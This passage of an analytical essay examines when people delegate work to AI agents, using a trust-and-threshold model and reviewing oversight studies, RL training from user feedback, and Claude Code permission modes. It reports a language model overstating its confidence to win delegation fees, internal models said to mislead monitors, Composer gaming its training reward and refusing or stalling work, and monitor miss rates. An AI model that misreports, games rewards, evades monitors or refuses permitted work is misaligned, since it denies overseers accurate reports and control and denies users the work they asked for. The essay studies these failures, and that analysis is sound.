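When people can choose to check an AI's work, many check even when they trust it. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) showed 56 engineering and computing students an AI's answers to questions about short videos, in 392 trials. After each answer, the students rated their trust from 0 to 4, then said whether, for a similar future task, they would reject the AI's help, use it and check the result, or delegate fully.

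When a student's trust rating was one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher. Yet students chose to check or reject in 79% of the trials with a rating of 3 or 4. At the maximum rating, they chose full delegation in only 27 of 64 trials. They delegated fully despite low trust just three times.

This is expected when people can supervise an agent, since supervision can be the best choice even when the agent is fairly reliable. High trust is therefore poor evidence that someone is ready to let an agent work alone. We can't tell from the ratings whether a particular student was too cautious, because a 4 on a trust scale is not a probability and nobody measured the students' *t*.

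Even at the same level of trust, the students' odds of choosing stronger delegation also rose by about 22% with each task in the session. They may have grown comfortable with the AI or become tired, and Chiatti and colleagues say the study's design can't separate the two explanations. If fatigue was the cause, willingness to delegate can rise without any improvement in the agent or in the user's opinion of it.

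The students only stated what they would do next time, so their choices had no consequences. Chiatti and colleagues therefore propose recording "delegation traces" while people work, which would show what they hand over, what they check afterwards, and whether they take back control when something goes wrong. The method, which they have not yet tested, could distinguish a user who hands over a whole migration and catches the one bad step from a user who hands over less but checks nothing.

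### Misleading records

The discussion so far assumed an accurate record, but users count what looks like a success. If the programmer's check misses half of the agent's failures, an agent with an *r* of 0.8 will appear to succeed 90% of the time. However carefully the programmer counts, their *b* will settle at 0.9, and they will fail to supervise an agent that needs it.

The agent's own reports can mislead too. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who can do each task by hand or pay an agent a fee to try it. Before each decision, the agent reports high or low confidence. Some agents are honest, but others act only to collect fees, which they earn whether or not they succeed. The user delegates if the chance of success is above a threshold. When checking costs nothing, this threshold equals the *t* from the previous section.

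Honest reporting cannot last in this game. If the user believed that every agent was honest, a failure after a confident report would look like bad luck, so an agent could claim high confidence on a task it expected to fail without harming its reputation. An agent that reports low confidence also avoids a test it would probably fail, because the user learns the outcome only by delegating.

Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to a language model and told it its true chance of success on each task. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They also gave it multiple-choice mathematics questions, on which it had to judge its own chances. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 points when it was asked directly and by about 19 points in the game. Among answers on which it reported at least 90% confidence, accuracy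 was 87% when it was asked directly and 74% in the game. A user with *t* = 0.8 would therefore be right to delegate on such reports only in the first setting.

In these calculations, a user who took the agent's reports at face value lost 68% of the gain that an honest agent would have provided. A more sceptical user would recover only part of that loss. About seven tenths of it would remain even for a user who knew exactly how the agent misreported, because the reports no longer separated easy tasks from hard ones well enough. The user was a formula and the model played a game with explicit payoffs, so the results do not show that commercial agents overstate their confidence to win work. Arghal and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback could create a similar incentive, but they did not test that.

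### Changes in trust at firms

Firms that test agents automatically before release face the same difficulty. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. In August 2026, 61% of respondents whose firms test AI before release said an agent or AI feature had passed the tests and then failed a customer in the past year.

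The surveys also covered whether firms let agents change live systems after automated tests alone, with no human review. In August, 56% of respondents at firms that use autonomous agents said their firms already allowed this for some changes (32%) or were building towards it within a year. That was down from 75% in July, while the share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

The samples are weak evidence that willingness fell 19 points in a month. August had 140 respondents and July, according to Renascence, had 108 firms. They were separate groups of volunteers from VentureBeat's readers and panel members. More of the August group had the final say on buying AI (53% against 44%), although the fall also appeared among those decision-makers alone, from 88% to 61%. Use of OpenAI's own testing tools nearly doubled over the same month, from 31% to 59%. Firms rarely change their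 tools that fast, so the two groups probably differed in more than seniority. In an earlier wave, which Machine Learning Times reprinted, about two-thirds of firms allowed unreviewed changes or were building towards them, though that wave may have counted firms differently.

If the July and August figures are roughly right, trust and results did not move together. According to a summary of VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, the share of firms that fully trusted automated tests nearly tripled between June and July, but in both months about half of firms reported a failure after passing tests. The fall in August could mean that firms had begun to learn from their failures, but Plumb notes that the data do not show the cause.

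VentureBeat also reported in July that firms which had suffered such a failure were the most likely to be removing human review. Firms keen on autonomy give agents more to do, so they will tend to have both more failures and more plans to remove review. A comparison of different firms at one moment can't show how any of them responded to a failure.

### When a stronger model is trusted less

Greater capability can even make people less willing to delegate. In the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates described models that were hard or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to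 stop training new models. OpenAI told Axios it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

The delegation rule shows how this can happen. The agent in the earlier example had *r* = 0.95 and *t* = 0.9, so letting it work alone was worthwhile. Suppose a stronger agent also saves 30 minutes per success and succeeds 97% of the time, but it has wider access and each failure loses the user 2,970 minutes on average. Its *t* is 0.99, which is higher than its *r* of 0.97, so a user with accurate beliefs who trusted the weaker agent should refuse the stronger one.

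A good record also means less if the agent can deceive the people checking it. One researcher told Axios that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or misled monitors about it. Each apparent success is then weaker evidence about *r*, so a careful observer should let *b* rise more slowly or stop counting such successes.

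The report relies on anonymous sources and concerns whether to release a model, not whether to give it a task such as a database migration. It is still good evidence that some of the people who know these models best have become less willing to see them used as the models have become more capable. This does not show that their trust is what limits the models' autonomy. If "acceptably" includes staying under human control, a model that evades its monitors has a low *r* however well it does on tests, and the staff who want to hold it back are judging it correctly.

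## How use improves the agent

When the programmer keeps an agent's code, deletes it or replies with an error message, the agent's developer can record that reaction and train the next version on it. Use can therefore raise *r* itself, as well as the user's estimate of it.

### From a log to a new version

RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a simple case. RLinf is a toolkit for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, gets a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. Its developers modified Continue, an open-source code editor that suggests the next piece of code as the user types. The editor reports a success if the user presses Tab to accept a suggestion, and a failure if the user makes other edits or lets ten seconds pass. These reports serve directly as the scores.

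An agent that works in many steps needs a more elaborate version of this loop. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the one that Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, uses for its own coding model, Composer. Each round starts with billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions with the current model. Cursor converts the users' reactions into scores and uses them to adjust the model's weights. It then tests the new version, because an update can make the model worse in ways the scores don't reflect, and releases it if the tests show no significant regression. A round takes about five hours, so several versions can go out in a day.

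People's use of agents provides some of the tests as well as the scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that the tasks in CursorBench, one of Cursor's test suites, come from real Cursor sessions.

Short rounds keep the training data up to date. Scores from an older model reflect mistakes that the current one may no longer make, and Jackson and colleagues warn that training on old scores can push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Users' reactions are also noisy, so each round needs a lot of them, which favours developers with many users.

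Cursor tested the method by giving different users different versions of Composer 1.5 over the same period. With the trained version, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and responses came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no baseline. If 70% of edits had stayed before, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring that to 71.6%, and it would take many such gains in a row to change the decision of a user with *t* = 0.9.

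The share of edits that stay is not *r* either, since a wrong edit also stays if nobody notices the mistake. If users miss half of an agent's failures, the developer's scores will leave out that half too.

Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) got a larger gain from a simpler product in *Echo*, which trained a code-completion model on what users at Tencent Cloud, part of the Chinese company Tencent, ended up writing. The user's own version contains a right answer, while a score can only mark a suggestion as wrong. The system records the text before and after the cursor, waits until the user moves on, and takes the code that is now between them. One model trims that code to the length of a useful suggestion, and an automated check discards bad samples.

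Over five months, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and the AI's share of all the code that users wrote rose from 35.2% to 38.3%. A model can raise its acceptance rate by making fewer suggestions, and Dong and colleagues did train theirs to make none in some situations, but that can't fully explain the improvement because the AI's share of the code also rose. Completing a line of code is much easier than running a migration, and they leave multi-step agents to future work. They also acknowledge that a user's final code may be a quick hack, which the model would then learn to reproduce.

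### A training fault that looked like caution

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever raises the score, including behaviour that nobody wanted. Cursor at first discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not lower its score. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid calls as failures.

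The other fault was that part of the score depended on the edits Composer made, so it lost no points for code it did not write. Suppose an edit earns 1 point if it stays and loses 1 if the user undoes it, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of staying then earns −0.2 on average, so asking a question scores better. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking for clarification. Cursor does want it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the scoring had no penalty for asking too often. The rate of editing would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the scoring.

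To a user, this would have looked like the agent becoming more careful. The agent was exercising less autonomy, although users were no less willing to delegate and the model may have been as capable as before. On any single request, a well-judged question is hard to distinguish from one caused by Composer's flaw. The difference would show over many requests, because a well-trained agent should ask mostly about unclear requests, whereas Composer asked mostly about risky ones.

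Software changes can also reduce apparent caution. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe a model that began refusing work as its context window (the text it can take into account at once) filled up, objecting that the task seemed too big. Cursor's engineers reduced this "context anxiety" by rewording the model's instructions.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such faults are easier to catch in live use, where real users notice when the work isn't done, than in simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. That is plausible for cheating that annoys people, but a polite question may not annoy them much, and Cursor's monitoring caught this one.

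### Longer tasks give rarer but clearer feedback

Most sessions with Composer are short, so Cursor usually learns a user's reaction within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer and return to the user every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but "crisper", because the user would judge a finished result instead of one edit. A programmer who reviews ten-minute pieces of work gives 48 verdicts in an eight-hour day. With four-hour jobs the programmer gives only two, but each is a judgment of whether the agent did the job, which is what matters for delegation.

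However, judging a job only as a whole reveals little about which step went wrong. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, explains that one run can span hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a single bad tool call among hundreds barely affects the final score. To address this, Cursor inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and sees how the model responds. It then trains the model to respond that way without the hint. This works only if the mistake has already been located.

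Supervision also affects what the developer can learn. If users stop an agent every few minutes, the developer gets plenty of evidence about short stretches of work but almost none about how the agent does alone for an afternoon. Real evidence about long unattended runs has to come from users who allow them, so users' willingness to delegate affects how reliable the agent becomes.

### A better model, better software or a better user

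Use can improve results through the model, the software around it, or the user. Heule and Katz work on the software, which engineers call the harness. The harness determines what the model sees, which tools it has and how it calls them. For example, OpenAI's models are trained to edit files in one format and Anthropic's in another, and a model makes more mistakes in the unfamiliar format. Cursor therefore gives each model the format it was trained on. In one concentrated effort in 2026, the team cut unexpected tool-call errors by an order of magnitude without changing any model.

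The team learns from use too. It tracks what fraction of the agent's code remains after set intervals, and has a language model look for signs of satisfaction in users' replies, such as moving on to the next feature rather than pasting in an error message. The team also compares versions of the harness on live users, and sometimes drops an idea as a result. For instance, it dropped a more expensive model for summarising long sessions because the model made almost no difference to quality.

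Model and software can also improve together. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug-finding agent built by Cognition and Applied Compute. The developers' colleagues tried an early version and complained that it kept reporting bugs it could have ruled out by looking up a variable's definition. The agent had no efficient tool for looking things up, so the developers built one and retrained the model to use it. They also measured how long colleagues waited before switching away from the agent, and used this to set the penalty for slow answers in the last phase of training.

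The third kind of gain is in the user's skill. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, staff doubled the agent's output by learning which tasks it could do. Unlike a new model, which reaches every customer at once, this skill stays with the person who has it. It may not fully carry over to a different model, since Heule and Katz find that OpenAI's models follow instructions more literally while Anthropic's Claude handles imprecise ones better. A user who delegates only what the agent does well also gives the developer few failures to learn from.

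All three gains can raise the share of code that users keep. Cursor tested two versions of Composer over the same period, so improvements in users' prompting would have raised both sets of results about equally. Tencent compared earlier months with later ones, so part of the ten-point rise could come from users learning to work with the suggestions.

### Whose data the developer needs

A user's estimate *b* depends largely on that user's own experience, but *r* improves with everyone's. A programmer who never delegates therefore learns nothing about the agent, even as it improves through other people's use. The Tencent product had over 10,000 daily users, who made an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million a day. If one of them stopped using it, the developer would lose about one ten-thousandth of its data, and that person would still benefit from the others' use. When the team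 gave the model to users outside Tencent Cloud, its acceptance rate was 37.55%, compared with 25.01% for the version without the new training.

More data helps. In a test on Python code, Dong and colleagues' model generally kept improving as they raised the number of training samples from 30,000 to 200,000, with no sign of levelling off. The test measured how closely the model's output matched a reference text, which is a crude proxy for usefulness.

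The outcome would be different if a whole field refused to use agents. The Tencent gains carried over from some programmers to others, which is no evidence that they would help an agent adjust a patient's medication. If hospitals as a group kept agents away from such work, the developer would lose nearly all feedback on it, and data from software firms could replace little of that feedback. Agents might then stay unreliable in medicine because hospitals had refused to use them, and each hospital that tested one would correctly conclude it was not good enough.

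A firm that delegates a great deal of work to agents can still keep the records out of training. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* promises not to train on the data of customers who turn on Privacy Mode, but Cursor may train on the code, prompts and editing actions of those who turn it off. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, recorded the same rule on 9 September 2026. A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Data policies* rules out training on code or prompts that commercial customers send to Claude Code unless they opt in, while individual subscribers choose whether to allow it. The firms with the most valuable work may therefore use agents heavily but contribute little to their training.

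Such promises help only if customers believe them. Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, had acquired it. In October, The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported an internal inquiry into events in the weeks before the August launch of Grok Bot, a personal agent. The existence of an inquiry doesn't show that data leaked, but a customer who reads about it may turn on Privacy Mode without changing their opinion of the agent.

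Some data reaches developers without any agreement. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) notes that people are more likely to publish a model's answer if it is correct. When a developer collects text from the web, those answers enter the next model's training, as happened with GPT-3.5 after the release of GPT-3. Users' choices about what to share act as a reward that nobody designed, and the paper warns that this reward can be hard to control.

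### How much practice an agent needs

A field's refusal to delegate to agents matters less if developers can make agents good without real use. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that outside coding they mostly can't. Reed claims that models get good at what they practise, which would explain why a model can outscore law graduates on the bar exam and still be far from able to work as a lawyer. For most work, AI companies have only writing about the task and no record of anyone doing it, which Reed compares to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Coding is the exception because a program is itself text, so the code people have written is a record of the work.

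Reed rejects the usual reply that better algorithms will learn more from less data, because learning a hundred times more efficiently gains nothing if there are no data on a task. Simulation fails too, in Reed's view, because its designers can't score a task they don't understand, and some facts don't exist until people act. For example, nobody knows whether customers will want a product until someone offers it to them. Reed also doesn't think that developers could perfect a method for learning on the job before sending the agent out, because they would need real problems to tell which method was best.

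Developers nevertheless made a lot of progress with simulated work in 2026. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it until the program's original tests pass. Composer also found ways to cheat on synthetic tasks, once by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that, for this later model, engineers specified the problems and groups of agents built the practice environments, some of which would have taken hundreds of engineers months. That undercuts Reed's picture of an engineer spending a week on each failure. But the training also included trillions of tokens of Cursor's usage data, so Grok 4.5 does not show how much of the progress needed deployment.

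Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a longer training run weighted towards problems that take many hours. Grok 4.7 beat Grok 4.6 on a test of clinical reasoning, by 56.7% to 48.5%, and on one of legal work, by 19.6% to 15.8%. Cursor's users mostly write software, so their data is unlikely to explain much of these gains. However, the newer model was also larger and ran at a higher effort setting. Reed would also object that benchmark scores can rise without any improvement in practice. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that passed automatic tests, which supports this objection.

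The bug-finding agent is a more direct test because its developers measured it both on tasks like those in its training and on bugs from Cognition's own code. On the familiar tasks, training closed the gap to Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model at the time, from 0.09 to zero on a scale from 0 to 1. On Cognition's code, the gap shrank from 0.49 to 0.29, so the improvement only partly carried over to new material.

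Reed counts Dwarkesh Patel among those who had argued that AI needs broad deployment to become generally capable. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel said he had changed his mind, partly because of rapid progress in fields where answers can be verified. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the progress that follows to produce expert-level AI in every field by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still holds that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive at work. Patel and Reed therefore disagree about whether automated researchers could supply those abilities before agents are deployed throughout the economy.

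Progress in mathematics is strong evidence that a model can become very good without users if a computer can check its work. It is weaker evidence that the same is true for negotiation or treatment planning, where the result depends on how people or bodies respond. Cursor's experience with coding is consistent with this, since Jackson and colleagues found it much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it.

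Reed's argument seems too strong where records of the work already exist. Hospitals have recorded years of treatment decisions and outcomes. Reed urges organisations with such data to use their bargaining power, which assumes that they hold something AI companies lack. A developer could buy those records or run its own clinic, as Reed suggests AI companies may run whole lines of business themselves. Either would be slow and expensive, but the agent could then improve at medicine without existing hospitals first delegating work to it.

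## How product design changes both factors

A developer can also change how much an agent does on its own without improving the agent or anyone's opinion of it. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can treat autonomy as "a deliberate design decision", separate from the agent's capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user. By that definition, a developer can choose any level of autonomy, but the agent may not be reliable enough to work at that level.

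### The user's role

The essay distinguishes five levels of agent autonomy by the user's role. An operator plans the work and asks the agent for help with parts of it. A collaborator shares the planning and work with the agent and can take over at any moment. A consultant lets the agent lead but gives it feedback and preferences. An approver steps in only to sign off on consequential actions or remove an obstacle, such as a missing password. An observer can only read the agent's log and switch it off.

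Feng, McDonald and Zhang describe how one agent, with the same model and tools, would handle a request to research how people use generative AI in the United States at each of five levels of autonomy. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms while the user browses, and when the user is an observer, it delivers a finished report.

The report may still be poor. The agent described earlier, which gets each step right with probability 0.99, finishes 50 steps without an error only 61% of the time. Its designer could remove every stop and make the user an observer, which would suit a user with *t* = 0.5 but not one with *t* = 0.9. Feng, McDonald and Zhang accept that capability may influence autonomy and note that a weaker agent can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks. Their claim is right about how much autonomy a product permits, but not about how much an agent can sustain.

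They propose measuring autonomy with an assisted evaluation, in which the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it counts as an observer-level agent. If not, a standby user helps, first only by approving or rejecting actions and then by giving advice, until the agent reaches the threshold. The agent's level is set by the least help it needs to get there.

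Suppose an agent succeeds on 61% of tasks alone, 80% with an approver and 92% with a consultant. It is an observer-level agent if the required success rate is 60% and a consultant-level agent if the required rate is 90%, with no change to its design. A better model inside the same product could also raise the agent's level. The evaluation therefore measures sustainable autonomy, which depends on both reliability and the required success rate.

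### Isolation, visible plans and automatic checks

Designers can also change the quantities that decide whether delegation is worthwhile. For example, they can lower *t* by isolating the agent. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced Claude Code features based on sandboxing, which confines a program to its own workspace. According to Anthropic's documentation, the operating system restricts which files and network connections the agent's commands can reach, so the agent needs to ask for permission less often.

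In the programmer's smaller job, a success saved 30 minutes and a failure lost 270, so *t* was 0.9. If the agent works in a sandbox on a copy of the database, a failed run might lose only the 10 minutes it takes to delete the copy and start again, which would lower *t* to 10/40 = 0.25. But somebody still has to run the tested migration on the live database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that sandboxes take a lot of maintenance, and that work needing the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. So a sandbox lowers *t* mainly for work that can stay inside it.

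*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 69.2% said they were less likely to let an agent delete files. Interviewees also considered whether they could undo the action. One wanted to do any deletions personally and kept backups in case something went wrong.

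In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) gave 73 undergraduates 16 tasks in a web application, such as creating a post or deleting a user. Fifty of them had an AI assistant that could do the tasks. These students were no less inclined to delegate deletions than other tasks, and differences between individuals accounted for about half of the variation in how much they used the assistant. The researchers had built the application for the study, so a wrong deletion had almost no consequences for the students, and *t* was probably low for every task. The result therefore does not show that people ignore risk. The large differences between individuals do suggest that no single default will suit everyone.

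A visible plan affects *b* because it gives the user something to judge before the agent acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied 248 people using agents that wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step in simulated tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agents worked well when the plan was good and users stepped in where necessary, but users easily misplaced their trust in plans that only seemed plausible. If a fluent plan raises the programmer's *b* from 0.7 to 0.95 while the agent's *r* stays at 0.7, the programmer will leave the agent unsupervised when it still needs watching.

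Logs help only if people read them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.0% of practitioners said they checked an agent's reasoning, logs or sequence of steps, but 42.1% sometimes cut short or skipped the reasoning because of lack of time, fatigue or too much information. Still, 57.9% wanted lasting records of what agents had done. They therefore advise developers to make important actions easier to find instead of displaying more. For the programmer, one line reporting that the agent had deleted a table would improve the accuracy of *b* more than forty pages of commands would.

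Automatic checks can raise *r* for the whole system without changing the model. Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour includes attempts to run migrations against a live database. A check that blocks such a command and lets the agent find a safer route turns some failures into successes. Suppose an agent has *r* = 0.90, and dangerous commands cause half of its failures. If a check catches 89% of those commands and the agent recovers each time, *r* rises to about 0.945. In the earlier example with supervision as an option, the programmer left the agent alone once *r* passed about 0.93, so the check would change the decision.

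Checks also block some harmless actions. In a sample of 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents, Anthropic found that its check wrongly blocked 0.4%, or one in 250. The agent usually only has to try again, but Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

### Claude Code's change of default

Claude Code offers several levels of autonomy with the same model. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes. In manual mode, the old default, the agent stops for approval before most actions. In plan mode, it explores the code and proposes changes before making any. In bypass mode, which Anthropic recommends only inside isolated containers or virtual machines, everything runs with almost no prompts. In auto mode, the new default, everything runs subject to the automatic check. A user can switch modes during a session with a keyboard shortcut.

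The switch on 14 August 2026 covered only some subscription plans, but newer versions of the software start in auto mode on every plan, both in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code.

The old default of asking permission had already stopped restraining many people. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts and started 25% of interactive sessions with the prompts off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

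The switch to auto mode therefore removes interruptions for people who had been approving every command, but for people who had turned the prompts off, it adds a check that can block the agent. Anthropic says that Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers were drifting towards skipping permission checks entirely. The check has since blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions. Anthropic kept the defaults that users had chosen themselves, though it may ask them once whether they want to change.

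Anthropic's main evidence for the switch is an experiment with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands (143), while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands (937). Testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so using both would have caught 943. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

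The testers were not working on their own code, so a bad approval had no consequences for them and they had less reason to read the prompts than the programmer with a live database. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. A refusal rate of 17% even early in a session is still very low for commands that Anthropic chose for being obviously dangerous.

The check also offers less improvement over a careful reviewer than over someone who approves actions out of habit. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. If 200 of every 10,000 jobs included a dangerous command, then at the rates in the experiment the testers would let about 173 through and auto mode about 22. A reviewer who caught 95% would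 let 10 through. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, which would include the programmer's final migration.

Anthropic also compared manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026, using real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session for harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. It found production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Because every session had been flagged, these rates don't describe ordinary use. Users had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have given their agents different work.

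Self-selection is a bigger problem for the claim that auto mode raises output. Among business customers that had adopted it, auto mode users shipped about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. But people who opt in to a new feature tend to be keener users and may have shipped more before it existed, so the 25% difference is not an estimate of auto mode's effect. A count of pull requests also does not measure the size or quality of the changes.

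All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product. Even if they are accurate, the switch changed several things at once. It let agents run for longer, its check probably raised *r* for many users, and people who no longer had to answer prompts spent less time on each job, which lowers *t*. Treating the switch as a natural experiment on willingness would require separating these effects.

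### What an approval rate measures

A 97% approval rate is weak evidence of trust, because most commands are harmless and an attentive reviewer would approve most of them too. If three requests in every hundred deserve refusal, a reviewer who reads everything and refuses exactly those three approves 97%. A user who reads nothing and refuses three at random has the same approval rate but catches, on average, only 3% of the bad requests. Telling the two apart requires knowing which requests were bad. This was possible in the experiment with paid testers because Anthropic had planted the dangerous command.

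Anthropic contrasts the 97% with the 39% of plans that users reject, and infers that people scrutinise plans more closely. That may well be true, but a plan combines many decisions, and a user can reject it over any one of them. If users object to 3% of steps, they will reject about 39% of sixteen-step plans without looking any harder at each step. Some rejections may also just be requests for a small change.

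The approval rate has also risen, from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier in 2026 to 97%. Over roughly the same period, users were writing more rules to let routine commands through without a prompt. That should have lowered the approval rate, because the remaining prompts would have involved riskier commands. The rise may reflect a better agent, less attentive users, or a change in how Anthropic counted prompts.

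The same ambiguity affects the review of finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests in public software projects during 2025. Approvals rose from 27.9% in their earliest reviews to 42.4% in their latest, while comments on the code fell by 22%. Reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less. Yu and colleagues think this fits habit better than well-founded trust, because a reviewer who had only gained confidence would still inspect the code closely.

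That inference is weak, because agents that wrote better code would also have received more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, and they acknowledge that developers updated all four main agents during 2025. Their better evidence is that approval rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date. If better agents had been the main cause, approval should have risen with the date. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. Both findings are consistent with habit, but also with reviewers learning from experience what an agent does well.

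Fatigue cannot fully explain approvals either. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people who did not work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model decided on some actions and passed the rest to the user. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

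People who wrote their own rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who judged every action and 54% for those with the automated reviewer. The difference between the rule-writers and the automated-reviewer group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group.

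The rule-writers approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, against 40% among people who judged every action. Fatigue alone would have made the rule-writers stricter, since they saw about 11 prompts each and the other group saw 18. Part of the gap comes from selection, because people who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, but selection does not explain all of it. For the lounge pass, 19 of 31 rule-writers approved the purchase, compared with 11 of 34 people who judged every action. Even if the four rule-writers who saw no prompt had all refused, the rule-writers' approval rate would have been 54%, against 32% for the other group.

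Yan's study cannot show why this happened. People who had already set rules may have relaxed because they felt the situation was under control. Participants in all three groups reported a similarly strong sense of control, although the rule-writers had less protection. The simulated day lasted only minutes and involved no real money or messages, so it is weak evidence about habits that form over months.

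The simulation shows that people may be unwilling to commit to a firm rule in advance even when it would have no downside. Every private-data action was unrequested, so choosing "never" would have blocked them all without blocking any useful work. Yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask", and they approved 32 of the 46 requests they received. Keeping the choice open was reasonable because they did not know in advance what the agent would ask for, but their approvals did not mean they would have authorised that access beforehand.

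Sometimes users cannot tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). A prompt might show the command that runs a script but not what the script would do to the user's files. Approving such a prompt is not evidence of a high *b*, because the user has no clear idea of what the agent is about to do.

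Practitioners gave Salerno and colleagues several reasons for checking requests or supervising agents less closely. In the survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 31.8% said they supervised an agent less after it had proved reliable. Both figures are self-reported, and people may underestimate their own carelessness. Only the second answer clearly describes growing trust. One interviewee stopped paying attention because the requests all looked alike, and another often approved them without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

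Salerno and colleagues therefore warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. If the programmer approves every command the night before a deadline, a product that learns from past decisions which actions to allow could keep allowing those commands long after the deadline.

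## What happens when the influences act together

Using an agent improves it and shows the user what it can do, but only a user who already trusts the agent enough will use it. A small model with invented numbers shows where this loop can lead.

### The smallest model

In each period, a user delegates a kind of task if *b* is at least *t*. The agent learns from the work, which raises *r* by 0.1(1 − *r*). The user then sees the results, which moves *b* halfway to the new *r*. If the user doesn't delegate, nothing changes. Each user has a separate agent that learns only from that user's tasks, as when a firm tunes an agent on its own code.

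Suppose two programmers both require *t* = 0.7 and both have agents with *r* = 0.75. The first puts *b* at 0.72 and delegates. After one period, *r* has risen to 0.775, *b* has moved halfway from 0.72 to 0.775, reaching 0.7475, and the programmer delegates again. The second puts *b* at 0.65 and does not delegate, so *r* and *b* stay where they are indefinitely, although the agent is already good enough.

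Suppose the second programmer's employer requires a one-period trial. The agent's *r* rises to 0.775 and the programmer's *b* to 0.7125. Because *b* is now above 0.7, the programmer keeps delegating after the trial ends.

| Periods of use | *r* | *b*, first programmer | *b*, second programmer, after the imposed trial |
|---|---|---|---|
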